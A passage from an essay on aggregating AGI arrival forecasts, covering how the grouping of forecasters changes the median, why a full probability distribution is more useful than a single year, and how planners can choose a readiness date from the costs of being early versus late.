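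Deciding who belongs in which group has a bigger effect, even with no new evidence about AI. Metaculus forecasters can read the AI Futures Project's posts and METR's data, so one could reasonably group them with the AI Futures authors. With three equally weighted groups, the median becomes 2043. Grouping LEAP's experts with the AI researchers instead, because they arguably share an academic background, gives 2034.

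More precise curves wouldn't fix this. Neither would doubling the number of forecasters in a group, because the result depends on how much weight the group deserves as a whole.

### Whether to report a distribution or a date

One argument for reporting the whole distribution is that informed people still disagree after years of looking at the evidence. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that most of the others are badly wrong, without a track record on this kind of question to justify that belief. Even forecasters with early medians often have wide ranges. In August, for example, Lifland's 80% window for the Automated Coder ended in 2070.

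A single year also hides differences that matter for planning. In the average of probabilities above, AGI has a 13% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, roughly when the current US presidential term ends, about a 21% chance of arriving in the four years after that, and a 54% chance of arriving after 2036. Conditions would be very different in each case, with different governments and possibly different leading companies, and a plan built around 2038 would suit few of them.

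People also tend to hear a median as a deadline. If a forecaster says "2030" and means a 50% chance by the end of that year, there is also a 50% chance that the event won't have happened by then. But if it hasn't, many listeners will decide that the forecaster was wrong and may ignore later warnings.

Planners can object that they can't act on a distribution. A budget needs an end year, a law needs an effective date, and agencies that work together need to work from the same assumptions. With a very wide range, such as 2028 to 2092, an official can also pick whichever year requires the least work and call it consistent with the experts.

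The reply is right that a plan needs dates, but the date should depend on the decision. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs $c$, and each year of being ready too late costs $l$. The expected cost is lowest if the planner aims to be ready by the date $t$ at which

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = \frac{c}{c + l}$$

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the planner should be ready by the date when the cumulative probability reaches 10%, which is 2028 under the average of probabilities and 2030 under the geometric mean. If the two errors are equally bad, the date is 2038. For a step that does little harm if delayed but a lot if taken too soon, such as closing a training programme for a profession that AI might replace, the date could be decades later. Planners can read all three dates off the same distribution, but no single published date would suit all three purposes.

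The combined distribution also helps planners judge whether a long project is worthwhile. For a research programme that pays off at the end of 2031, averaging the probabilities gives about a 30% chance that AGI arrives first, and the geometric mean gives 19%. If the programme would be worthless in that case, its expected value is 70–81% of what it would be if AGI were certain to come later. A planner who relied on a single date would miss this, cancelling the programme if the date were 2030 or ignoring the risk if it were 2038.
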